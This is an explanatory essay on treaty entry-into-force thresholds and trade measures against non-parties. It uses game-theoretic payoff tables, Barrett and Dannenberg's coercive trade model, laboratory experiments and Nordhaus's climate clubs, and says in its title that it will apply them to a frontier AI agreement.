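# Minimum participation clauses in treaties: how entry-into-force thresholds and trade measures bring states in, and what they could do for an agreement on frontier AI

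## Treaties, free riding and coordination games

A minimum participation clause is a provision that keeps a treaty from binding anyone until enough states have ratified it. "Enough" can mean a number of states, a share of some total such as emissions, or a list of particular states. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, contains such a clause, and so does the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. (A protocol, as the Pacific environment secretariat SPREP (2025) explains, creates legally binding obligations and in most cases is subsidiary to another treaty.)

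A minimum participation clause determines when a treaty takes effect. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) argues that the clause can also make every government want to join, if its threshold is set at the right level and it is combined with restrictions on trade with outsiders. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would need an entry rule too. Judging what that rule could do requires a little treaty law and game theory.

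### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they agree on another rule. The outvoted states lose nothing, because adopting a text doesn't bind any state.

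The next step is signature, which for some treaties is enough to bind the state. Many others also require ratification, a separate act by which a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. If the state has yet to ratify, its signature expresses only a willingness "to continue the treaty-making process", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Even so, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. States that did not sign at the start can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification and, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), usually happens once the treaty is in force.

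Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state is a party to a treaty only once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it, so ratification alone is not enough. Entry into force is the moment at which a treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Article 24 lets the negotiators choose the manner and date. If they don't, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented. A minimum participation clause usually relaxes this default of unanimity. Until the treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it has only a duty not to undermine it, and that duty lapses if entry into force is "unduly delayed". Negotiators can also agree to apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime. The wait can be long. States adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

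A party can withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit provision, a party has no right to withdraw unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one, and then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, unless the treaty provides otherwise, it does not end merely because withdrawals have left fewer parties than it needed to enter into force.

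No authority can force a state to join a treaty. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter, but the wording does not cover trade pressure. The convention itself binds only the states that chose to join it, 119 of them according to a United Nations record copied in 2026.

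### Why staying out pays

Consent is an obstacle mainly because joining a treaty is not always in a state's interest. Joining is often not in its interest when the treaty provides a global public good, which is a benefit, such as an intact ozone layer, that every state enjoys whether or not it contributes. A state that enjoys the good without contributing is free riding.

Barrett and Dannenberg use an example with five identical states, each of which either contributes or stays out. Every state gets 2 for each contributor, including itself if it contributes. A state that stays out also keeps the 5 it would have given up by contributing.

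| Number of other states that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff from staying out | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

In every column of the table, a government gets 3 more by staying out than by contributing. If nobody else contributes, it gets 2 by contributing and 5 by staying out. If all four others contribute, it gets 10 by contributing and 13 by staying out. Staying out is its best choice whatever it expects the others to do, so all five stay out and each gets 5, although each would have got 10 if all had contributed. A state that contributes gives up 5 and produces 10 in benefits, but 8 of the 10 goes to other states. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated.

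A partial agreement can still be worth having. Three contributors get 6 each, more than the 5 they would get with no agreement. The two outsiders, though, get 11 each, and any of the three contributors could get 9 by dropping out. So there is a smallest group that gains by acting together, but the payoffs give its members no reason to stay in it.

In 1988, for example, a conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below that year's level by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the target individually, and none of them did. The explanation in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) is that cutting emissions alone is costly and brings little benefit to the country that pays. Governments miss targets for other reasons too, but the pattern matches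 the prediction in the table.

Free riding is less of a problem in trade agreements. Two countries that lower tariffs for each other also face a dilemma, since each would like to keep its own tariff while the other drops one. But there are only two of them, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, and if one cheats, the other can put its tariff back up against the cheater alone. States can't withhold the benefits of protecting the ozone layer from a single free rider. A state that responds to free riding by ceasing to contribute hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider.

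### Coordination games and Schelling's diagram

Not every problem among states has this shape. In a coordination game there are at least two stable outcomes, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. ("Stable" means that no player gains by changing its choice alone; economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.) Barrett and Dannenberg construct one from the table above by adding the gains from trade and the tariffs that members of an agreement and outsiders impose on each other:

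| Number of other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A state that expects no others to join should stay out, since it would get 17 rather than 2. If it expects all the others to join, it should join too, since it would get 22 rather than 13. Full participation and no participation are therefore both stable.

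A diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling is the standard way to show the difference. His paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) studied either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. It opens with an ice hockey player who thinks it foolish to play without a helmet but does so because the other players do. Ratification is the same kind of choice. Negotiating a treaty involves many decisions, but once the text exists, a government usually has one yes-or-no decision left.

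The horizontal axis of the diagram shows how many *other* players join, here from 0 to 4, and the vertical axis shows the payoff to the player who is deciding. One line gives the payoff from joining and the other the payoff from staying out, so the higher line at any point marks the better choice. For the first table, the lines are parallel, with staying out always 3 higher. For the second, the line for joining starts far below the other and crosses it at 2.5 on the horizontal axis. A government therefore does better outside if it expects two others to join (15 against 12) and better inside if it expects three (17 against 14).

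That crossing is the tipping point, the number of participants beyond which each remaining state does better by joining. The number of states must be whole, so in this example three must join before a fourth gains by following. The fifth then gains even more.

The two games call for different remedies. Schelling argued that reaching the good outcome in a prisoners' dilemma requires coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make everyone's choice conditional on everyone else's. In a game with two stable outcomes, it may be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to make the right choice, because then no one has a reason to choose differently. Without that expectation, people can stay trapped at the worse outcome, each waiting for the others. One of his examples is carrying a weapon, which a person may prefer to do only if everyone else is armed. In a footnote,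 he asked whether the same might be true of nations and nuclear weapons.

He also showed that a difference in population size can be enough to separate the games. Suppose the payoff lines cross only after a fixed number of players have joined. A large population has enough players to reach that point, but in a small one the lines end before they meet, and the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

In a coordination game, the payoff-dominant stable outcome is the one that gives every player more. In the second table, this is everyone joining, which gives each state 22 rather than 17. The risk-dominant outcome is the safer one when a player is unsure what others will do. If a government thinks each of the other four states is as likely to join as not, it expects two to join on average. With two others in, it gets 12 by joining and 15 by staying out, and if it joins alone, it gets only 2, compared with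 17 if no state joins. Staying out is therefore risk-dominant, even though all five states would be better off if all joined. In general, staying out is safer if the tipping point is more than half of the other players.

All this assumes that states are identical, so that only the number that have joined matters. Schelling knowingly made this assumption as a starting point. Real states differ in size and in what they can contribute, so the tipping point may depend on which states have joined as well as how many.

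### The threshold and the tipping point

The threshold is the legal condition in a minimum participation clause, and negotiators can set it at any number they like. The tipping point depends on states' incentives. Other provisions of the treaty may move it, but negotiators cannot choose it directly.

The second table shows what happens when the threshold is below the tipping point. If the threshold is two, the treaty enters into force once two states ratify, and each member gets 7. A third government would get 12 by joining and 15 by staying out, so it stays out, and the two members would be better off without the treaty. If the threshold is three, the fourth government joins because it gets 17 inside and 14 outside, and the fifth joins because it gets 22 inside and 13 outside. No threshold has this effect in the first table, because there is no tipping point. However many states have joined,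 the next one loses 3 by joining.

Even with a threshold of three, members have an incentive to leave until a fourth state joins. Each of the three gets 12 and could get 15 by leaving, whereas each of four members gets 17 and would fall to 14 outside. Until the fourth joins, the agreement depends on treaty law to keep the three in. Barrett and Dannenberg, who set entry into force at the tipping point, assume that it does, citing the Vienna rule that parties must perform a treaty in good faith. Given the usual notice periods for withdrawal, that assumption is fairly mild for a short interval, but it is stronger if the remaining states take years to ratify.

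Climate scientists use "tipping point" differently, to mean a level of warming past which some part of the climate system changes abruptly. Barrett means this physical danger when he writes of "abrupt and catastrophic" climate change. It does not affect where the lines in Schelling's diagram cross.

### Barrett's question

In an interview with Dreifus (2015), Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, describes his work as explaining why international cooperation is needed, and "when and why it succeeds or fails". Much of his work is about which treaty rules change the game that states play. A rule that leaves the payoffs in the first table unchanged will achieve little, even if many governments support it. In *Getting to Zero*, the slides for a lecture on climate technology, Barrett writes that the essential need is to transform the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game.

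Barrett argued in 2008 that a climate treaty must get states to participate, get the participants to comply, and require deep cuts in emissions. Any one of these is easy if negotiators give up another. For example, almost every state joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and every party complied, but the convention did not require any of them to reduce emissions.

In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett (2016) argues that states struggle both to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Besides the Montreal Protocol, one of his favourite examples is MARPOL, the agreement on oil pollution from ships, which gave coastal states reason to keep tankers that did not meet the new standard out of their ports. Three years later, Barrett and Dannenberg were more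 guarded about linking trade to a public good. They argued that the link at best produces a coordination game, and that states acting individually cannot count on reaching the better of its two outcomes.

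## What a minimum participation clause does without sanctions

Under a minimum participation clause, a government that ratifies commits to contribute only if enough others do the same. In the five-state example, a state that contributes alone gets 2, when it could have kept 5. If it instead ratifies a treaty with such a clause and no other state follows, the treaty never enters into force and the state keeps its 5. Ratifying early still takes up parliamentary time, but the government no longer risks contributing while everyone else free rides.

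Removing the risk of acting alone does not remove the temptation to stay out while others contribute. In the example, a state did better by staying out when all the others contributed (13 against 10). How far the clause can reduce that temptation depends on the threshold.

### The five-state example with a threshold

The table gives the payoffs for thresholds of three and five. A state that contributes still gives up 5 and provides 2 to every state. If too few states ratify, nobody contributes and every state gets 5.

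| Number of other states that ratify | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of three: payoff from ratifying | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Threshold of three: payoff from staying out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Threshold of five: payoff from ratifying | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold of five: payoff from staying out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A state is pivotal if its ratification decides whether the treaty reaches its threshold. With a threshold of three, a government that expects exactly two others to ratify is pivotal. It gets 6 by ratifying and 5 by staying out, so it ratifies. A fourth state would get 8 by joining and 11 by staying out, so it stays out, and so does the fifth. The clause raises the combined payoff of the five states from 25 to 40, out of a possible 50. Participation stops at the threshold because this game has no tipping point.

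A threshold of three also doesn't determine which three states join. Each would rather be one of the two outsiders, who get 11. McEvoy's *Not It*, a laboratory study of this kind of choice, found that people were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more.

With a threshold of five, the treaty enters into force only if every state ratifies. If the other four have ratified, the fifth gets 10 by ratifying and 5 by refusing. In all the other columns it gets 5 either way, so ratifying can't hurt it and may help. All five therefore ratify without any sanction, and each gets 10.

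Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) point out in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* that failure is also always a stable outcome, because a player who expects the agreement to fail anyway has no reason to join. They argue that this outcome is fragile, because nobody would lose anything by joining.

The clause also does little to keep states in once the treaty is in force. Suppose the threshold is three and exactly three states ratify. Before entry into force, any of them could block the treaty by refusing to ratify, but would then get 5 instead of 6. Afterwards, a state that withdraws while the other two go on contributing gets 9. The treaty survives the withdrawal under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, but the remaining two get only 4 each, so they have a reason to leave as well. Negotiators can instead provide that the treaty lapses if membership falls below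 the threshold, so that a state withdrawing from the three would get 5 rather than 9.

### Why a threshold of five may not hold

A threshold of five, which looks best on these numbers, depends on a threat that is not credible. If one state refuses to join, the clause requires the other four to abandon the treaty and get 5 each. But if they go ahead without the fifth, they get 8 each and the refuser gets 13. Abandoning the treaty would therefore hurt the four, and a government that foresees they will go ahead has a good reason to refuse.

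Without breaking any rule, they could sign a new treaty with a threshold of four or, if the existing text allows it, apply that text provisionally.

A threshold of four has the same weakness. If one of the four refuses, the remaining three get 6 each by going ahead, which is more than 5. A threshold of three holds, because if one of the three refuses, the remaining two would get only 4 each by going ahead, so they would give up. Three is therefore the highest threshold the states in this example could be counted on to respect.

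In practice, the refuser is gambling that the other four will go ahead without it. They might give up instead, because a new treaty takes time and four parliaments may have to vote again. In that case the refuser gets 5 instead of the 10 it would have had by ratifying. With these payoffs, refusing is the better choice only if the refuser thinks the chance that the others will go ahead is above 62.5 per cent. A high threshold therefore has some effect even when nobody fully believes that the others would give up, and more where a replacement treaty would be slow or politically difficult.

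### Barrett's result on self-enforcing agreements

The standard theory also predicts three members for this example if the treaty has no minimum participation clause. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so it has to be in each member's interest to stay. In this theory, an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

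*Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) sets out a simple version in which members contribute only if each ends up at least as well off as with no agreement. The stable number of members is the cost of contributing divided by the benefit that one contribution gives each state, rounded up. In the five-state example, 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, so the stable number is three. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop contributing, and the one who left gets 5 instead of 6.

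This formula has an awkward consequence, which appears when the benefit changes and the cost stays at 5:

| Benefit of one contribution to each state | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable agreement | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Combined gain if all five contribute | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Combined gain from the stable agreement | 5 | 15 | 30 |

When the benefit is only 1.2, all five states join, because four contributors would get 4.8 each, less than the 5 they started with. When the benefit is 4, two contributors are enough to come out ahead, so the other three can stay out without endangering the agreement. Participation therefore falls as the benefit rises, and the share of the possible gain that the agreement secures falls from 100 to 40 per cent.

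Adding states makes the shortfall much worse. With 100 states and a benefit of 2, the stable agreement still has three members. It secures 585 of a possible gain of 19,500, or 3 per cent.

In Barrett's own model, states choose how much to contribute as well as whether to join. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives an example from the 1992 working-paper version with ten identical countries. If they act separately, each cuts its pollution by 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three form an agreement, those three cut 120 units each and get 4,600. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three. Full cooperation would give every country 20,000. The stable agreement secures about 12 per cent of the possible total gain.

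The remaining members punish a country that leaves by cutting less, since large cuts are less worthwhile for a smaller group. If one of four members left, the other three would each reduce their cuts from 160 units to 120. This punishment is credible because it is in their own interest, but for the same reason they can't make it harsher. The country that left would still gain 600.

Barrett also tried a model in which the same states interact repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. He counted only punishments that the states wouldn't prefer to call off when the time came, a test that the threshold of five fails. In both models, agreements achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share the resource.

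FAO also reports versions of the model in which the stable number of members can be anywhere from zero to all countries, rather than always three, depending on how costs and benefits vary with effort. But when there are many countries, a large number join only if cooperation gains very little over acting separately. These versions still treat countries as identical, and unequal countries may need a different kind of threshold.

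According to *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004), the standard model cannot explain agreements with high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol. The paper lists six ways economists have modified the model, including adding a minimum participation clause.

### Thresholds that states choose themselves

In *Creating a good atmosphere*, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied which ratification level is best for a greenhouse gas treaty with such a clause, and how likely countries are to agree on one. They found that the best level stays fairly stable when circumstances change, and that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. Barrett was less hopeful and saw large numbers as the problem. One plausible reason large numbers might help is that they make it easier to predict what share of countries will be willing to join.

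Uncertainty about which states are willing to join matters for the choice of threshold, because a high threshold makes free riding harder but also makes it easier for one unwilling state to block the treaty. Suppose that each state in the five-state example has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to ratify, perhaps because its parliament votes against. A threshold of five can then be met 59 per cent of the time, and a threshold of four 92 per cent of the time. If the willing states always reach the threshold when they can, the expected combined payoff is 39.8 with a threshold of five, 43.4 with four and 39.9 with three. Four is best, even though one state free rides whenever all five could have joined. If the chance of failing to ratify is only one in fifty, five is best again, at 47.6 against 44.9 for four.

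*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) examines why countries with an incentive to free ride would accept a minimum participation clause that constrains them. It models the treaty as a game in three stages: countries set the minimum number of members, decide individually whether to sign, and then choose their policies. Only some countries sign, just enough to meet the threshold, and the threshold keeps them from leaving. All countries may accept the threshold, including some that do not intend to sign.

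The five-state example helps explain this. A government that plans to stay out gets 5 if there is no treaty, 11 if three others join and 13 if four do, so it has good reason to vote for a clause that makes the others pivotal.

Whether the states would choose a threshold below full participation depends on how much the last contributions are worth. Under the original payoffs, a government that doesn't know whether it will end up inside or outside, and thinks each state equally likely to be a member, can expect 8 from a threshold of three, 9 from four and 10 from five, so it votes for five. If contributions after the third produced no benefit, it could expect 8, 7 and 6, and would vote for three even though two states would free ride.

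The model assumes that the chosen threshold will hold. It has no fourth stage in which the signatories can drop the threshold after one country refuses, which is the point at which the threat in the five-state example failed. Gerber and colleagues object instead that the countries in the model choose the threshold by unanimous vote, but nothing explains where the unanimity rule came from. A modeller could add a stage to explain the rule, but that stage would also need explaining.

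### Votes and refusals in the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had 72 people in groups of six choose a threshold and then decide whether to join. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, members had 60 seconds to vote on how many would have to join for an agreement to take effect. They could see one another's votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. Each person then decided whether to join, and could not reverse that decision. A screen showed how many others had already joined or refused, so everyone could tell when their own choice would determine whether the group reached its threshold. If it did, those who had joined paid 10 each. Otherwise nobody paid, and each person got 10.

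For half of the groups, each payment gave every member about 4.5, however many paid. The best result for the group was for all six to join, which gave an average of 27 each. For the other half, payments after the third added nothing. Three members then got 13.5 each and the three outsiders got 23.5. If all six joined, everyone got 13.5, and three of the six payments had been wasted. (In half of the groups of each kind, some players benefited a little more than others. This made no significant difference to how often agreements formed.)

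| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a threshold of six | 61% | 27% |
| Votes for a threshold of three | 5% | 43% |
| Rounds with any agreement | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Success of a threshold of six | 82 of 86 | 22 of 31 |
| Success of a threshold of three | 4 of 6 | 28 of 59 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When everyone's contribution was useful, the players mostly voted for full participation and then nearly always achieved it. When three contributors were enough, more than a quarter of the votes still went to a threshold of six, which helped nobody and took 10 from each player who could have stayed out. When these groups adopted a threshold of three, the agreement failed more than half the time.

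Players who cared only about their own earnings would not behave like this, because a pivotal player who refuses to join an agreement of three gives up 3.5. In 29 of the 31 failures, someone who had voted for a threshold of three or more still refused to join, and 18 of those people had voted for exactly three.

McEvoy and colleagues suggest that people refuse to join because they dislike unequal outcomes. In an agreement of three, each member ends up 10 behind each of the three outsiders, an average of 6 behind the other five players. In the model they use, a person refuses to join if this average shortfall bothers them more than 0.58 times as much as losing the same amount of money. Such a person may still vote for a threshold of three, hoping that three others will join.

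A later experiment supports this account. McEvoy and Stranlund kept the required number of members fixed and widened the gap between what members and free riders earned, and agreements formed less often. But when they kept the gap fixed and raised the required number, which left fewer free riders to resent, agreements did not form more often. They suspect that more people are harder to coordinate.

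It is less certain how much the clause itself contributed to the 2011 results, because no group played without one. McEvoy and colleagues compare the 87.5 per cent with three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no minimum, where groups earned between 22 and 60.5 per cent of the maximum. The gap is large, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The success rate of 82 in 86 was also achieved with a threshold that players could not abandon, because the software would not let five players who had joined under a threshold of six go ahead without the sixth.

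Gerber and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when people can abandon it. They put 196 students in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token contributed to a common pool returned 0.4 to everyone in the group. Students who joined an agreement had to contribute all 20. If all four joined, each got 32. If three joined, each of them got 24, and an outsider who contributed nothing got 44. If there was no agreement and nobody contributed, everyone got 20.

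Some groups needed all four players to join, and others needed only three. A third set first tried for four and, if that failed, could try again with three. This rule makes the weakness of a high threshold explicit, because a player who refuses knows that the other three can still go ahead.

Agreements formed in 57 per cent of rounds when all four had to join, 44 per cent when three were enough and 53 per cent with the second chance. These differences were not statistically significant. Lowering the threshold made agreements smaller without making them more frequent, and average payments into the pool fell from 13.6 tokens to 9.3.

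The second chance did less damage than it should have in theory. People were less willing to join at the first attempt when they knew there would be another, and all four joined in 35 per cent of rounds instead of 57. This drop was only weakly significant, and payments averaged 12.4 tokens, which was not significantly lower than under the strict rule. The fallback worked less well than the same three-member threshold did on its own. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the others learned from the failed first attempt that someone intended to free ride, which put some of them off joining. They also doubt that most people dislike inequality as strongly as McEvoy's explanation requires, since many groups accepted an agreement with one free rider.

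The strict rule failed in 43 per cent of rounds, even though no one could lose anything by joining. In the 2011 experiment, a threshold of six almost always succeeded in the groups where all six contributions were useful. Those players had voted for the threshold themselves and could watch one another join, whereas Gerber's students had to decide at the same time. Governments are more like the 2011 players, since ratifications are public and come one at a time.

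In both experiments, free riders benefited fully from the others' contributions. A minimum participation clause can't change that by itself. Barrett proposes adding restrictions on trade with non-parties to make staying out less rewarding, but warned in 2008 that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility too.

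## How trade measures create a tipping point

A trade measure is a restriction that the parties to a treaty place on trade with non-parties. It makes staying out costly, and the cost rises as more states join. An outsider faces tariffs from only one trading partner if the treaty has one party, but from almost all of them if nearly every state has joined. In the five-state example, the gain from free riding stays at 3 however many states join. So if trade is valuable enough, there is a tipping point, a number of parties past which an outsider loses more in trade than it saves by not contributing.

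In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett modelled a treaty of this kind. He found that the threat of sanctions could sustain full cooperation only if the treaty also had a minimum participation clause. Without one, a government that expected few others to join would stay out, because by joining it would lose trade with everyone outside the small group. When the treaty had the clause, every state in the model joined, so the parties never had to restrict trade.

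Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coercive trade agreement. It raises tariffs on outsiders, whereas an ordinary preferential trade agreement lowers tariffs between its members. Tariffs were already low when Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2019, so they thought threatening to raise tariffs would give members more leverage than offering to cut them.

### Deriving the tipping point

The model has N identical states. Each contribution to the public good gives β to every state, including the contributor. A state that stays out keeps α, the value of what it would have given up. It therefore gains α − β by free riding, whatever the others do. In the five-state example, α is 5 and β is 2.

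A state also gets b from each partner it trades with freely, and a smaller amount, c, from each partner when both impose tariffs. Members trade freely with each other, and so do outsiders. Members impose tariffs on outsiders, who respond with their own.

Suppose that k other states have joined, which leaves N − 1 − k others outside. The state that is deciding then has these payoffs:

| Choice | From the public good | From trade |
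|---|---|---|
| Join | β(k + 1) | bk + c(N − 1 − k) |
| Stay out | α + βk | b(N − 1 − k) + ck |

Subtracting the payoff from staying out from the payoff from joining gives the gain from joining:

(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β)

The part before the minus sign that precedes (α − β) is the effect on trade, and α − β is the free ride that the state gives up. The gain is zero at the tipping point, where the number of other members is:

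k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

The last denominator has a 2 because each new member changes the comparison twice, giving members one more partner to trade freely with and outsiders one fewer.

### Thresholds of three and four

Barrett and Dannenberg work through two cases with N = 5, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0. If b is 3, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5 other states. This is the coordination game from earlier, in which each state gets 22 if all five join. If b is 1, there is less trade to lose, and the tipping point rises to 2 + 3/2, or 3.5. The payoffs are then:

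| Number of other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Payoff from staying out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

A government that expects three others to join still does better by staying out, which gives it 12 rather than 11. It gains by joining only if four others join. The legal threshold should therefore be four when b is 1, and three when b is 3.

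With the threshold at that level, a state can't lose by signing. If too few states sign, the signatories owe nothing and trade goes on as before. Each state then gets 17 if b is 3 (12 from trade and 5 from not contributing), or 9 if b is 1. If enough sign, the remaining states gain by joining too, and every state gets 22 if b is 3, or 14 if b is 1. This argument depends on the remaining states acting on their incentives.

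That condition matters more when b is 3 than when b is 1. If b is 3 and the treaty enters into force with three members, each gets 12 until a fourth joins, which is 5 less than with no treaty. A threshold of four would remove this risk, because four members get 17 each, the same as with no treaty, even if the fifth state never joins. If b is 1, four members get 11 each, which is already more than the 9 they would get with no treaty. Negotiators who doubt that the last states will join therefore have a reason to set the threshold above the tipping point, although a higher threshold is also easier to block.

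### Why the tipping point is always past halfway

Suppose that exactly half of the other states have joined. A state that joins trades freely with the members and exchanges tariffs with the non-members. A state that stays out does the reverse, and its trade is worth just as much, so it stays out to gain from free riding. More than half of the others must join before the trade advantage of joining can outweigh that gain.

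The risk-dominant outcome is therefore that no state joins whenever the game has a tipping point, not only in the earlier example. More valuable trade lowers the tipping point toward half, but it always stays above half.

The tipping point depends on the ratio of the gain from free riding to the gain from trading freely with all the other states. As a share of the other states, it is one half plus half of that ratio. In the five-state example, if b is 3, the ratio is 3/12 and the tipping point is 62.5 per cent. If b is 1, the ratio is 3/4 and the tipping point is 87.5 per cent. When the ratio is above one, as it is in this example if b is below 0.75, the tipping point would be more than all of the other states, so the game remains a prisoners' dilemma.

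A treaty that requires more of its members therefore needs a higher threshold or more trade at stake. With b at 3, the tipping point would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 if staying out saved 9 instead of 3.

In Barrett's 2016 model, a complete ban on trade between members and outsiders makes both sides lose the gains from trade. This happens even if no outsider retaliates, because when one country stops buying from another, the other loses sales. If the loss is the same for each partner, the tipping point is again half of the other states plus an amount that depends on free riding. The Montreal Protocol's narrower ban covers only ozone-depleting substances and products that contain them.

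### If outsiders cannot retaliate

The tipping point is lower if a rule stops outsiders from retaliating with their own tariffs. A state gets *a* from a partner when it alone levies a tariff, and *d* when only the partner does. In the model, *a* is larger than *b*, and *d* is smaller than *c*.

A state that joins alone can now levy tariffs on everyone else without suffering any in return, which gains it (a − b)(N − 1). A state that alone stays out faces tariffs from everyone and loses (b − d)(N − 1). Barrett and Dannenberg show that four games are possible, depending on how these two amounts compare with the gain from free riding, α − β:

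| Lone member's gain from tariffs | Lone outsider's loss from tariffs | Game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than α − β | Smaller than α − β | Prisoners' dilemma | Nobody |
| Larger than α − β | Smaller than α − β | Chicken | Some states |
| Smaller than α − β | Larger than α − β | Coordination game | Everybody or nobody |
| Larger than α − β | Larger than α − β | Cooperation game | Everybody |

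In a game of chicken, a state wants to join when few others have and to stay out once most have, so membership stops partway. This happens only if a state that levies a one-sided tariff gains more than the target loses. Tariffs usually destroy some of the gains from trade, so this case seems unlikely.

Some illustrative numbers show how much the outcome depends on retaliation. If b stays at 1, a is 1.5 and d is −0.5, a lone member gains 2 from its tariffs, which doesn't make up for the 3 it gives up by contributing, but a lone outsider loses 6. This is still a coordination game, but the tipping point is one other state instead of 3.5. If b is 3, a is 4 and d is −1, a lone member gains 4 from its tariffs, so a state would join even if it expected no one to follow. Every state therefore joins, and the treaty needs no threshold.

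Once outsiders can retaliate, joining is never a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever other states do. A cooperation game becomes a coordination game, or a prisoners' dilemma if too little trade is at stake. A game of chicken always becomes a prisoners' dilemma.

### A climate club and its tariff

The best-known proposal of this type assumes that no country retaliates. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) suggested that a group of countries agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would bring high participation as long as the agreed price was no more than $50 a ton.

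Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions. If the United States stayed out, it would emit about 800 million more tons a year and cause $16 billion of damage in other countries. A 2 per cent tariff levied by all the other regions would cost it $10 billion. The damage each region would do by staying out adds up to $124 billion across all 15, and the tariff's cost to each adds up to $102 billion. Nordhaus concluded that the penalty is about the right size, although it matches some regions' emissions better than others'.

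The United States would gain $23 billion if it were the club's only member. Nordhaus sees this as an advantage of tariffs over most other sanctions, which also hurt the states that impose them. Members would gain from the tariff, so they would want to carry out the threat. But outsiders would have the same reason to levy tariffs in return, so he proposed "climate amendments" to international trade law that would allow the club's tariff and prohibit retaliation.

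Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because a country refrains from levying tariffs only if it expects others to refrain too. The promise would also be hard to get. Governments would have to agree to the amendments, and one that planned to stay out would have little reason to give up its best defence against the club.

The model also leaves unclear whether a club needs a minimum participation clause. Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find stable groups. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, when the algorithm finds that every region joins, one can't tell from the result whether each region would have joined regardless of the others or only because it expected them to join. A club needs the clause only in the second case.

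### Would members carry out the threat?

If outsiders do retaliate, members may prefer to drop their tariffs once the treaty is in force. Suppose b is 3 and three of the five states have joined. Each member gets 12 while the two sides levy tariffs on each other, but would get 18 if the members kept contributing and returned to free trade with the two outsiders. Keeping the tariffs makes sense only if they are likely enough to bring the outsiders in, which would raise each member's payoff to 22. An outsider that expects the members to drop the tariffs has a reason to wait, just as a state might refuse to join under a threshold of five, betting that the others would go ahead without it.

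In the model, treaty law obliges members to keep the tariffs. But Barrett argued in 2008 that trade restrictions must be severe to overcome free riding, and that more severe punishments are usually less credible.

His example of a trade threat that worked comes from a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

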